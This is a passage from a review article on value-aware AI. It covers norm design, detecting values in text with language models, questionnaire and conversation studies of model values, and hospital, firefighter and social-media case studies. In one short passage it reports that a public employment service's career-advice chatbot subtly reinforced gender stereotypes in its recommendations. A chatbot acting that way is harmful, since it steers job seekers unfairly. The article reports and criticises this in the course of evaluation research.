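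Montes and colleagues later addressed part of this problem. They created a language for describing rules and a program that turns each description into a game, then used game theory to predict what players will do. They also enabled agents to estimate another agent's values and judge a norm from that agent's point of view. An agent in such a game can respond to a fine, but if it obeys a rule only because of its payoffs, it will break the rule as soon as enforcement ends, while a person who has internalised the rule may continue to obey it.

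The simulation also leaves out legitimacy. Montes and Sierra write that values legitimise the enforcement of norms, but no variable records whether taxpayers accept the taxes. The norms tuned for equality would score 0.95 whether a city voted for them or an occupying army imposed them. Noriega and Plaza come closer to accounting for legitimacy by assessing how acceptable a policy is to each stakeholder, as well as how well it works and what it costs. But they calculate acceptability from the policy's effects and costs, so a stakeholder's objection to having had no say would not affect the result.

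One of Sierra's examples suggests that participation matters. In 1435, 84 farmers in the Horta, an irrigated area in Spain, approved formal rules for sharing water, some of which they had already followed for a long time. The farmers elected officials, held weekly meetings to settle conflicts and took water in turns, so neighbours could easily see who was cheating. Sierra gives a sanction rate of 0.8%. The tax model could represent the easy monitoring as a high chance of detection, but it couldn't represent the farmers' role in making the rules. The example can't show whether monitoring or participation kept violations rare.

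These omissions matter much more for a city's taxes than for a market in which only software trades. Taxpayers can evade, protest or vote. The operator of a software market can make forbidden actions impossible, and the rules don't have to seem legitimate to work.

### Value-norm equilibrium

In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda centred on the relationship between norms and people's own values. They treat each person or organisation, together with the software agent that acts for it, as one actor. A system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when the norms that govern its actors align with the actors' values, so that actors can follow both. The equilibrium can break down when people join or leave, or when values, technology or laws change.

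Ajmeri and colleagues distinguish six types of misalignment, with examples mostly from a pandemic.

| Conflict between | Example |
|---|---|
| A person's action and their own values | Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it |
| A person's action and a norm | Someone doesn't wear a mask |
| A person's values and a norm | Vaccination is mandatory for someone whose values oppose it |
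| A person's values and society's values | A lung patient works with people who don't wear masks |
| A norm and society's values | A vaccination requirement continues after the pandemic |
| A norm and society's behaviour | Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule |

The people in the tax society have no values of their own, so the three conflicts that involve a person's values can't occur there. The simulation can represent tax evasion and a poor fit between a norm and a value the designer chose.

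According to Ajmeri and colleagues, no framework yet unifies formal norms with the values that actors express or that a program infers from their behaviour. This is largely fair. Montes and Sierra connect norms to values, but the designer writes the value functions. Serramia and colleagues do use people's survey answers, although their case study reduces these to average opinion. The agenda has six challenges:

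- **A common representation.** Norms are usually explicit rules, while values are often hidden and have to be inferred. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest treating repeated violations, complaints and emotional reactions as signs that the two conflict.
- **Measures of alignment.** Compliance rates don't show whether people obey out of conviction or fear. Ajmeri and colleagues also write that no measure captures how far norms promote values, which overlooks the formula from Sierra and colleagues.
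- **Tipping points.** Small conflicts can build up until people suddenly abandon a norm. A successful norm can also change people's values permanently. Nobody has formalised these thresholds for value-norm equilibrium.
- **Speed of change.** Norms that change too slowly become irrelevant, but if norms or values change too quickly, people can't coordinate.
- **Revising norms because of values.** Existing methods often change a norm only when people disobey it or it fails to achieve its purpose.
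- **Reflection on values.** When an actor repeatedly finds no way to satisfy both its values and the norms, its software should prompt it to reconsider its priorities and ask the person it represents when necessary.

The paper contains no experiments. Its last challenge is risky because it involves guiding a system towards equilibrium partly by influencing its members' values. Ajmeri and colleagues ask for human involvement and respect for autonomy, and they accept that disobedience can be desirable. But a measure of how well values and norms fit each other doesn't show whether the norms improved or the people gave in. A city could get the same score by repealing an unfair tax or by persuading its residents to approve of it.

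## Using language models to detect, measure and apply values

Ajmeri and colleagues suggest treating complaints as a sign that a norm conflicts with people's values. A program that does this has to recognise values in what people write, and language models have made that much easier to attempt.

Researchers use language models in three ways that are easy to confuse. They have a model *detect* values in people's text, *measure* the values that a model's own answers express, or have a model *apply* values stated in plain language. Suppose a resident complains to the city that a curfew treats everyone like a criminal. A detector should find self-direction in the complaint. Someone measuring the model's values would check whether its own comments on the curfew favour freedom or security. The city could also instruct the model to apply a value, such as respect for residents' autonomy, when it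 replies, but a model that labels the complaint correctly could still write a condescending reply.

Researchers add to the confusion by using the word "values" loosely. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, which reviews 281 papers on language technology, finds that they use it for written principles, signals from human feedback, ranked sets of rules and directions in a model's internal representations. In the largest group, which has 75 papers, developers tune models on people's preferences and mostly don't model the values behind them. The review recommends that researchers who have only collected preferences avoid the term "human values" unless they can justify it.

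### Detecting values in text

Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues (2026), in *ValuesML*, describe what they believe is the largest collection of text with value labels. It contains 2,648 news articles and excerpts from political manifestos, with 74,231 sentences in nine languages. The 66 annotators all had research experience with values. They marked passages, chose from Schwartz's 19 values, and recorded whether the text presented each value as attained or constrained. For example, they would record societal security as attained in "The new lighting has made our streets safer" and as constrained in "The cuts have made our streets dangerous."

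The experts often disagreed, despite training with flashcards and regular meetings about difficult cases. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 after merging them into the original ten, both below a common minimum of 0.667. These figures also seem to leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw none, because they cover only passages that overlap by at least half their words.

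Curators then settled the disagreements to produce one set of labels. *Whose Values?* (2025) objects to the common assumption in this research that each text has one correct label. A detector tested on the curated labels is marked wrong for some interpretations that a trained expert shared.

The contest ValueEval'24 used this collection, and Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Touché 2024*, report the results. They call the annotators' agreement sufficient, but the 0.546 they give is the figure for ten values, while the contestants had to choose among 19. The contest scores systems by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported values that are correct) and recall (the share of actual values that the system finds):

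F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The overall score is the average over all 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Overall | Universalism: nature | Humility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, trained on the labelled texts | 39 | 63 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, without training examples | 25 | 55 | 15 |
| Simple trained baseline (BERT) | 24 | 55 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Texts about nature tend to use distinctive words, which may explain the high scores. Humility appears in only 0.2% of sentences, so trained systems had few examples to learn from. GPT-4o relied on the written definition instead and did better. Once the value in a sentence is known, deciding whether the text presents it as attained or constrained is much easier. The best score was 83, compared with 52 for random guessing.

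Detectors also transfer poorly between kinds of text. The best system from the 2023 contest scored 56 on that year's short arguments but, without retraining, only 20 on the 2024 news articles and manifestos. None of the organisers' four tasks for 2026 concerns values (*Overview of Touché 2026*, 2026).

Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, used an English version of the same collection to test what helps models detect values. Their best trained classifier scored 31, while the best of three much larger language models, given no training examples, scored 24. Providing the whole article helped the trained classifiers but generally not the language models. Adding short definitions of the values and explanations of how similar ones differ raised every model's average score by 1 to 3 points.

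The definitions could also mislead the classifier. In one sentence of an article, a minister argues that a country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the classifier labelled it benevolence. When it was also given the full article and two notes on societal security, it labelled the sentence societal security, as the annotators had. But the notes also led it to add that label to another sentence in the same article, which the annotators had labelled only as conformity to rules.

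A sentence is less likely to express values that are opposite each other on Schwartz's circle than values that are neighbours. In *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), Yeste and Rosso used the circle to adjust a classifier's output, favouring neighbouring values and discouraging opposites. This changed the labels of about 2.5% of sentences and made the combinations of values fit the theory better, but accuracy stayed the same. A randomly ordered circle did not improve the fit. A detector still shouldn't rule out opposing values, because some sentences do express them, as when a politician promises both tradition and adventure.

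These experiments tested GPT-4o and open models released in 2024 and 2025, mostly with simple instructions. They don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. Even with a better model, the experts would still disagree about what the right answer is.

### Giving questionnaires to language models

Researchers often start measuring a model's own values with the questionnaires that Schwartz designed for people. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the 40-portrait version to Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Zhang and Han gave the 57-item survey to 30 models and collected over 50,000 answers, according to *GYROval* (2026), which compares several such tests.

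If a model's answers change when researchers reword the question, the answers may reflect the wording more than any lasting priority. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models and 35 people sort the same 140 statements about values into nine columns. Only eight statements fit in the top column, so respondents could not rate everything as important. Each model did the sort ten times at each of two randomness settings. Some models gave almost the same ranking every time, and others varied considerably. Rewording the instructions also changed the results noticeably. Models that ranked the statements consistently did not necessarily rank them as people did.

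The comparison with people has a weakness because Zheng and colleagues derive the human pattern from differences between 35 individuals, but each model's pattern from differences between repeated runs of that model. The differences between runs may be mostly noise, and if a model's rankings barely vary, the method cannot calculate a pattern.

Schwartz's circle describes how value priorities vary from person to person, so a single set of answers from one model can't reveal it. Rozen and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2024) that the correlations between a model's values depended on the prompt. When they told the model to answer as a person who cares about a particular value, the correlations resembled human ones. This suggests that the model has learned which values tend to go together in people. It is much weaker evidence that the model has priorities of its own with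 the same structure.

Questionnaire answers are also an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that they often differ from the values models express in open-ended conversations. It also reports that larger and more heavily aligned models generally score higher on socially desirable traits, so some answers may reflect training to give acceptable replies. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) sets up a direct test. It combines 56 of Schwartz's specific values with 132 scenarios and, for each combination, includes one action that agrees with the value and one that rejects it. Researchers can compare the resulting 14,784 actions with the values a model states. Zheng and colleagues cite this research as showing that stated values need not match behaviour.

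*Value Portrait* (2025) replaces abstract items with realistic ones. Its 104 questions come from sources such as chatbot conversations and advice columns, and each has five possible replies. A reply counts towards a value, such as benevolence, if people who score high on that value tend to identify with the reply. A model is then prompted to rate how similar each reply is to its own thoughts. The researchers average the results over six versions of the prompt, which reduces the effect of wording but does not show how large that effect was. Relative to its own average, Mistral Large scored highest on benevolence (0.37) and lowest on tradition (−0.31). Models trained to reason before answering scored higher on universalism and benevolence than their ordinary versions.

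*GYROval* reports that the consistency of *Value Portrait*'s items ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 across models. The average for people on the European Social Survey's short questionnaire is 0.57, but that questionnaire has only two or three items per value, while *Value Portrait* has about 55 scored links per value, and longer scales usually have higher consistency. The test also relies on a model's self-reports, so high consistency doesn't show that the model would give benevolent advice.

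### Values in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, looked at actual use instead. They defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer depended on more than facts. Claude then extracted the values from each conversation, and the researchers grouped them into a hierarchy.

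"Values in the Wild" identified 3,307 different values that Claude expressed in conversations with users. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent. But over half of the mentions concerned practical matters or knowledge, such as clarity and accuracy, which his theory hardly covers. The values also depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Autonomy appeared as patient autonomy in healthcare and team autonomy at work.

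However, how often a value appears is a poor measure of its importance. Claude may express helpfulness in a quarter of conversations because people ask for help, and this doesn't show whether helpfulness would outrank honesty in a conflict. The 3.0% of conversations in which Claude strongly resisted the user are more informative, because there it gave up some helpfulness for another value. Some of the labels may also describe skills rather than values, since a clear explanation of a spreadsheet need not reflect a commitment to clarity.

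Human reviewers judged that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how many values the extraction missed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the values and had also produced 91% of the sampled conversations, so it could overlook its own habits, such as a subtle bias in career advice.

In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025), Motnikar, Baum and colleagues looked for value violations by a career-advice chatbot that a European public employment service had built on ChatGPT. They selected 187 ethically sensitive conversations from 16,908 sessions and used concepts from the IEEE 7000 standard to analyse the chatbot's 593 responses. They identified nine core values, including truthfulness, and 32 ways the chatbot violated them. For example, it offered users a varied choice of careers but subtly reinforced gender stereotypes in its recommendations.

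Reading the conversations by hand let the researchers describe how each failure could harm users, which a list of expressed values doesn't do. But they divided the conversations among themselves and discussed their codes instead of measuring agreement, because they consider value judgements too subjective for such measures. Another team might therefore list different failures.

### Stating values in plain language

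A developer who wants a model to follow certain values can write them down. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) studies doing this through instructions in a prompt. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, is much longer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. It removed much of the detailed guidance on style but kept firm boundaries and human oversight.

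Written statements and formal groundings leave different things open.

| | Written statement | Formal grounding |
|---|---|---|
| What it leaves open | What a word such as "care" requires in a particular case | Anything the formula doesn't measure |
| Who interprets the value | The model, each time it answers | The engineer, when writing the formula |
| How to check compliance | People or other models judge samples of behaviour | Engineers run test cases or prove properties |

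The uHelp member who made 10 requests for help and 2 offers scores −0.8 for balanced give and take under the corrected formula, even if she has just had surgery. A language model given the instruction "members should give as well as take" could make allowances for the surgery without a rule about it, but it might be less lenient with another member in the same position who explained it badly. The formula treats both members alike, but it ignores the surgery, which most people would consider relevant.

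Checking a written value is also harder. Somebody has to recognise it in the model's answers, which can be difficult, as it was for the experts who labelled news articles. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a blunt medical answer shows honesty or a lack of care. Another language model used as a reviewer has to interpret the same ambiguous words and may make the same mistakes. A reviewer who only checked that the career-advice chatbot suggested a range of careers, for example, would have missed the stereotypes.

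Prompting the model to explain its decisions doesn't solve the problem because, as Zheng and colleagues point out, generated explanations may not reveal the real basis of a decision. A model can quote "human agency" to justify an answer it would have given anyway. With a weighted sum, by contrast, an engineer can trace how much each value contributed to the result. A model that follows a written statement therefore doesn't automatically meet Osman's requirement that a system explain its behaviour through values, and a text in ordinary language isn't the formal representation that Steels requires.

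A formal rule is safer for a prohibition that a program can test, such as never sharing a patient's records with an employer. Written values are more useful when the relevant circumstances are too varied to list. A system can use both, with the language model choosing only among actions that the formal rules allow.

### Values as patterns of attention

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman designed a definition of values with language models in mind. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), they define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing. The person must care about paying attention to these things as part of how they want to live, and not only as a means to something else. Someone who values supporting a grieving friend might notice when the friend wants to talk, when they would prefer silence, and which practical tasks have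 become too much for them.

In one method, a language model interviews people about what they would consider in a specific situation. The model summarises each value on a card that lists what to pay attention to. Participants then judge whether one value is wiser than another in that situation, and these judgements connect the cards in a *moral graph*. In a trial with 500 Americans, the situations included a request for advice about abortion. About 89% of participants felt that the process represented them well.

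This definition resembles Lewin's in treating a value as a guide to choices rather than a goal that someone can reach. It is more specific than Schwartz's labels, because two people who both rank benevolence first may pay attention to quite different things. The cards also give a language model more guidance than the single word "care", but they don't weight the considerations, so the model still has to decide what to do when the friend wants company but needs sleep. The trial elicited values and combined them into a graph but didn't train a model on the result, so participants' satisfaction can't show that a model would follow their values.

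Edelman, Lowe, Klingefjord and others extended the idea in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues for "thick models of value". These would distinguish lasting values from passing preferences, represent the social setting of a choice, and support reasoning about new cases. The paper criticises utility functions and preference orderings, the usual tools of value awareness engineering, as well as unstructured text, so its objections apply to written specifications too. It also extends the aim from AI systems to institutions, because a model that faithfully serves a company can still harm people if the company's goals conflict with what those people value.

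### Could language models write the groundings?

The closest experiment is the Madrid group's *Value Lens* (De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski, 2025), in which a language model generated a description of each value, with tags and examples, from two articles on Schwartz's theory. Experts corrected and extended the descriptions. A model then used them to find values in the sentences from ValueEval'24, and a further step graded how strongly a text supports or opposes each value.

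De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues report that this performs about as well as specially trained systems, but their comparison is unfair in two ways. First, they calculated their F1 of 0.328 over all labels together, while the contest scores they compare it with are averages over the 19 values, each scored separately. By the contest's method, their score is 0.301. Second, they tested 7,600 of the 14,904 validation sentences, exactly the number that express at least one value. They therefore seem to have left out the sentences without values, where a detector can raise false alarms. Even so, only about a quarter of the values their system reported were correct, and it found about half of those present.

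The experiment also has no comparison with descriptions that experts wrote alone, so it can't show how good the model's drafts were. It doesn't test the grades of support and opposition, which a decision-making system would need most.

Language models may not reliably express a chosen value when asked to. *Value Portrait* first had GPT-4o write replies meant to express a chosen value, but this succeeded only 11.25% of the time, according to *GYROval*. *Value Portrait* then generated replies without a target value and used people's ratings to find out which values they reflected.

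De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *Beyond Value Elicitation*, use narrative moral profiles instead of lists of values. They observed people making decisions in role-playing games and had GPT-4o write a profile of each player. To test the profiles, they compared the model's predictions with the players' answers to new dilemmas. Their proof of concept suggests that a model can summarise someone's moral outlook in context, but the narrative must still be interpreted before a program can use it to score an action.

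In these experiments, no model wrote a property such as uHelp's ratio of offers to requests for the community to check. Current models can easily turn such a definition into code, but no one has yet tested whether they can work out which definition a community would accept. Fluent writing may also make people less likely to question a draft definition.

A language model would be more useful for proposing several groundings and inventing cases where they give different results. For uHelp, it could invent members who score differently under a formula that rewards balance than under one that rewards generosity, and the single parents could say which result looks fairer.

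Language models could also supply the comparisons from which other programs learn groundings, since experts' answers are scarce. In the Swiss train study, for example, the researchers could have used a model to choose the more comfortable route where their definition left this open. The program would then learn the model's standard of comfort, so the researchers would still have to ask some travellers whether they shared it.

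## Trying the systems with doctors, firefighters and online communities

Researchers spent several months in 2023 and 2024 discussing the four principles of medical ethics with three doctors at Hospital del Mar in Barcelona. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues report in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles* that the discussions led to equations for beneficence and non-maleficence and to three norms for autonomy. They found no clear norms for justice, which also depends on how the hospital treats other patients.

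### Treatment decisions at Hospital del Mar

The planned tool would work alongside the hospital's Therapy Intensity Level scale, known as NIT. Staff and the patient, or the patient's representative, agree on one of five levels. Level 1 allows everything that might prolong life, level 3 excludes resuscitation and intensive care, and level 5 allows only comfort care. A program can easily check whether an action fits the level. The tool would add feedback on the four principles and on other values, such as cost efficiency.

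The plans differ on whether the system should also give advice. According to VALAWAI's *Medical Protocols*, it recommends actions. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues stress in *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field* that it makes no statements about right and wrong and leaves the doctor to weigh the values.

The researchers describe each patient case by criteria (such as age, frailty and discomfort), an action, and the change in the patient's state. In Case #4, a frail 73-year-old with less than six months to live entered the hospital at level 4, which allows only symptom control and palliative care. A doctor inserted a catheter into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort. The doctors who assessed the case judged that the procedure promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency. The procedure also didn't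 fit level 4, and they noted that the patient should have been at level 3.

This case is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account of non-maleficence. They write that doctors judge it by pain, quality of life and expected survival, among other things. Here pain and quality of life improved, yet the doctors marked non-maleficence as demoted. They may have expected shorter survival, or counted the harm of the procedure itself, which is not on the list of criteria.

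The suggested formula for beneficence and non-maleficence compares the patient's state before and after the action:

alignment = sum of (criterion before − criterion after)

If discomfort falls from 3 to 1, the action gains 2 points. This scoring works only if lower numbers are better. On the Barthel index, which measures independence in daily activities, higher numbers are better, so an improvement from 60% to 90% would count against the treatment unless engineers reversed the scale. The two principles also need different criteria or formulas. Otherwise they would always get the same score, although the doctors judged them differently in Case #4.

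The three norms for autonomy require staff to inform patients about the consequences of treatment (unless the patients prefer not to know), respect their wishes and not pressure them. The medical team would record whether each norm was satisfied. However, the study's three variables cover whether the patient understood the instructions, received information about the treatments and decided independently. None covers whether the doctors respected the decision. If a well-informed patient freely refused an operation and the surgeons operated anyway, all three variables would be 1 and a weighted sum would give the maximum autonomy score.

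### Searching for the doctors' formulas

To include more people's views, the researchers designed a study with questionnaires. Five professionals first examine 75 real cases and identify those in which an action might promote one principle and demote another. The researchers vary the details of these cases to create about 150 synthetic ones. Ten doctors and nurses then assess them in two phases:

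1. Each participant sees 15 cases, including the diagnosis, and predicts how the action will change the patient's state.
2. Each participant sees 45 different cases, with the predicted changes but without the diagnosis. For each principle, they answer "promoted", "demoted", "not affected" or "don't know".

Three people therefore judge every case in the second phase. The team hides the diagnosis because it expects only the patient's criteria to affect these judgements.

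*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses similar labels to measure values in clinical decisions, and also requires every case to involve at least two of the four principles. Such dilemmas are informative, but a formula fitted to them may be less accurate for routine care.

An evolutionary search then looks for a formula that reproduces the answers, coded as 1 for promoted, −1 for demoted and 0 for not affected. It combines the variables and whole numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The search rewards accuracy and penalises complexity, for example with this score:

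score = −(average error) − λ × (number of operations)

Suppose doctors judge whether autonomy was promoted or demoted in ten cases. In six, staff followed all three norms, and the doctors answer "promoted". Staff broke one norm in three cases and two norms in the last, and the doctors answer "demoted" for all four. Three possible formulas compare as follows, where *n₁*, *n₂* and *n₃* are the three norms.

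| Formula | Average error | Operations | Score if λ = 0.1 | Score if λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always promoted) | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | **−0.8** |
| *n₁* + *n₂* + *n₃* − 2 | 0.3 | 3 | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 2 × *n₁* × *n₂* × *n₃* − 1 | 0 | 4 | **−0.4** | −1.6 |

The last formula matches the doctors' view that breaking any norm demotes autonomy. But with a large penalty for complexity, the search would select the formula under which every action promotes autonomy.

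The published rules for building formulas also mistakenly allow a formula to include the participant's answer. A formula containing only that answer would have no errors and no operations, so it would always score best. This is probably a notation error, but a programmer who followed the rules literally would learn nothing about the doctors' views.

None of the group's three hospital papers from 2024 and 2025 reports the participants' answers, a fitted formula or how often the doctors agreed. In 2025, Osman described the study as ongoing. The level of agreement is important because a single formula can hide disagreement. If two doctors answer "promoted" and one answers "demoted", the prediction with the smallest average error is "promoted", the same as if all three had answered "promoted".

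### From single treatments to whole protocols

Hospital del Mar has over 800 medical protocols, and the researchers want to assess these too. They start from the actions that a protocol covers. As in the method of Serramia and colleagues, requiring an action that promotes a value scores at least as high as permitting it, and prohibiting it scores negatively. The protocol's score combines the scores of its norms, but the researchers have not yet chosen how to combine them.

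*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a program that writes the protocol. An algorithm called BAAL uses regression to learn from labelled cases how far each action is likely to promote each principle. A second algorithm, BPR, then finds the *Pareto-optimal* actions for each patient state, meaning those for which no alternative does better on one principle without doing worse on another. The user chooses one of these actions, and the protocol makes it obligatory for patients in that state.

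The paper states that such a protocol is aligned with all four principles by construction, but this doesn't follow. Suppose an operation that the patient has refused scores 0.9 on beneficence and −0.8 on autonomy, while medication that the patient accepts scores 0.3 and 0.7. If the two options score the same on the other two principles, both are Pareto-optimal. A user who selected the operation would create a protocol that requires violating the patient's autonomy. Requiring a minimum score on each principle would prevent this. The paper contains no experiments, and the group has yet to analyse the method's effects on the hospital's protocols.

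### Policies that disadvantage the poor

The philosopher Adela Cortina coined the term *aporophobia* for fear and rejection of poor people. Osman summarises a simulation that tests policies against the values of fighting inequality and discrimination. Experts classified policies as aporophobic or not, and the researchers then simulated the policies' effects on a population. Aporophobic policies led to greater inequality, but Osman doesn't give the size of the difference.

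How informative this result is depends on the model. Suppose four people have incomes of 5, 15, 20 and 25, and the city pays a benefit of 5 to anyone with an income below 10. If the benefit requires a registered address and the poorest person is homeless, nobody receives it and the Gini index is 0.25. Without the address rule, the index would be 0.18. This simple calculation shows that the rule increases inequality, so no simulation is needed. A simulation becomes useful when people respond to a policy, for example by moving or looking for work, but its results then depend on whether the modellers have described those responses correctly.

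### Training firefighters

Many fire services in Ecuador traditionally emphasise self-sacrifice, while the Catalan Fire Brigade makes firefighters' safety an explicit priority. Catalan recruits discuss value conflicts in class, but may find it hard to apply the lessons under pressure. *Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) therefore proposes a simulation that scores a trainee's decisions.

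After consulting members of the brigade, they chose professionalism and proximity, the values in the simulated learning test described earlier. The trainee faces a fire in a residential building with four people inside. The simulation has 400 possible situations, which differ in the intensity of the fire, the number of occupants, visibility, equipment and the firefighter's health. Each action gets a score for each value:

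| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the situation | 1 | −0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Suppress the fire aggressively | 0.6, or 0.3 if equipment isn't ready | 0.5 |
| Evacuate one person | 0 to 1, lower in dangerous conditions | 1 |

Pointless actions, such as evacuating an empty area, score −1 on both values.

In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a similar simulation to evaluate a cautious protocol of assessing the situation, putting out the fire and then evacuating everyone. Each step counts 0.7 times as much as the previous one. They report scores of 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity.

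Their calculation has two mistakes. It takes three steps to put out a moderate fire, although two are enough under the simulation's rules. It also deducts 0.1 from the professionalism score of each evacuation for poor visibility, although the firefighter has already assessed the situation. The corrected scores are:

professionalism = 0.3 × (1 + 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.7² × 0.8 + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ + 0.7⁶) ≈ 0.85

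proximity = 0.3 × (−0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7² × 0.2 + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ + 0.7⁶) ≈ 0.18

The factor of 0.3 keeps the scores between −1 and 1.

Under the training paper's stricter injury rule, every evacuation without ready equipment injures the firefighter, even when the fire is out. The same protocol never prepares the equipment, so the third evacuation incapacitates the firefighter and leaves one person inside. With the same discounting, this run would still score about 0.81 on professionalism. The paper's scores are based on the choice of action, not its outcome, and include no penalty for incapacitation, whereas the other version gives −1 on both values. A trainee could therefore be incapacitated and still score highly on a value that is supposed to prioritise firefighters' safety.

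The program also shows trainees better alternatives. In *Bridging the Gap*, it found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for the same starting situation. The one with the highest proximity score (0.74) begins by evacuating people immediately and scores 0.48 on professionalism. Osman and colleagues have implemented the training system and simulated firefighters' actions, but they have not yet tested it in real training, which they hope to do with the Catalan brigade.

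### Social media and social robots

VALAWAI's social media case, led by Sony, uses data from real online discussions. Its aims include moderation, monitoring and encouraging ethical behaviour. The progress report for October 2023 to March 2025 in CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* says that the moral values people express help distinguish viewpoints in immigration debates more finely. The team wants to use this to recommend posts that oppose a user's view but match their moral profile. For example, someone who opposes immigration on grounds of fairness might see a post that supports it for the same reason.

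The project's planned outputs include an online observatory that displays moral values in social media and a plug-in for monitoring them. The progress report describes findings about online debates but does not describe any test of whether such recommendations reduce polarisation.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a project outside VALAWAI, deals with ranking the feed itself. It argues that ranking posts by engagement is not neutral because it may favour individualistic values. Both projects deal with large platforms, where users have less say in what a value means than the communities that discussed fairness for uHelp did.

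In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme give the example of a home cleaning robot that has to decide what to do when guests arrive or someone is ill. Like Sierra and colleagues, they treat a value as a preference over states of the world, so a household might prefer a quiet room with a dirty floor to a noisy room with a clean one.

Abbo and Belpaeme began with a focus group of people aged 15 to 29 who had no experience with robots. Participants saw domestic robots mainly as tools for chores, and worried most about safety and privacy. A review of two decades of research then identified 26 recurring concerns, which the researchers grouped under eight values, including privacy, autonomy and dignity. Older people who live alone might have different priorities from the focus group, for instance about companionship.

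In the planned robot, language models would interpret the situation and work out which values are involved. Abbo and Belpaeme recognise that the models may reflect the values of only part of the population and that their reasoning is hard to verify, so they are also considering a formal model. In another part of the project, researchers gave a Furhat robot, a robot head with a projected face, a dialogue system that can respond to what the robot sees, and reported on six interactions with it. These interactions tested the robot's ability to use visual information in conversation, which it would need before it could recognise a household's values. User studies of the full design were still to come.

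VALAWAI has also studied people's reactions to robots. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* lists, among the project's outputs, a report on user studies of trust and of how people perceive value-aware AI. Such studies can show whether people see a robot as value-aware, but a robot could give that impression by following a script.

### What developers can use today

The design of VALAWAI's toolbox is based on the global neuronal workspace, a theory of consciousness in which separate processes in the brain share information. The toolbox has three levels of components. C0 components connect a system to the world, C1 components combine information and control actions, and C2 components supervise the system's behaviour in light of its values.

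VALAWAI's *C0* describes components including interfaces for email, the Furhat robot and patient treatments. VALAWAI's *C2* describes calculators for three measures covered earlier: the alignment of a set of norms with a value, each norm's Shapley value and the compatibility of values.

The source code is public, mostly under the GPLv3 open-source licence. VALAWAI distributes the components as Docker containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs to run. The code for the firefighter simulation in *Bridging the Gap* is also public. A developer could reproduce that simulation or build a prototype that scores a set of norms, but would still have to define the relevant values and check those definitions with the people affected.

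### Explaining a decision through values

A value-based explanation should state which values an action promotes or demotes and by how much. It should also give the facts behind each judgement, the priorities used to resolve conflicts between values, and whose priorities they were. It is more useful if it also includes what would have changed the decision.

Suppose that the catheter in Case #4 reduced discomfort from high to low but carried a risk of infection, and that pain medication was an alternative. An explanation for the doctor might be:

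> The catheter promotes beneficence because it should reduce the patient's discomfort from high to low. It demotes non-maleficence because it could cause an infection. It also falls outside treatment level 4. If avoiding harm matters more to this patient than the extra comfort, pain medication is the better choice.

The published record of Case #4 contains the doctors' judgements but hardly any of their reasons. A program that learned only from such judgements could give a judgement but not the reason for it. In the newer study, professionals are asked which criteria affect a value conflict, which would supply some of the reasons. The form of the learned model also matters, because an engineer could trace a judgement back to the patient's discomfort with a short formula from the evolutionary search, but might not be able to with a complex regression model.

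In a similar example from the firefighter paper, a trainee receives feedback that entering immediately showed commitment to rescuing victims but put firefighters' safety at risk because the team was not ready. Osman and colleagues suggest that language models could write such feedback in future, although generated explanations may not give the real reasons for a score.

Osman considers this research underdeveloped and plans to build on formal representations of values. Researchers would also have to test whether explanations help people notice a bad decision, since a convincing explanation could make people trust the decision more.

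In the table below, bold type marks capabilities that researchers have worked on directly with doctors, firefighters or potential users. None of this work tested a finished system in everyday use.

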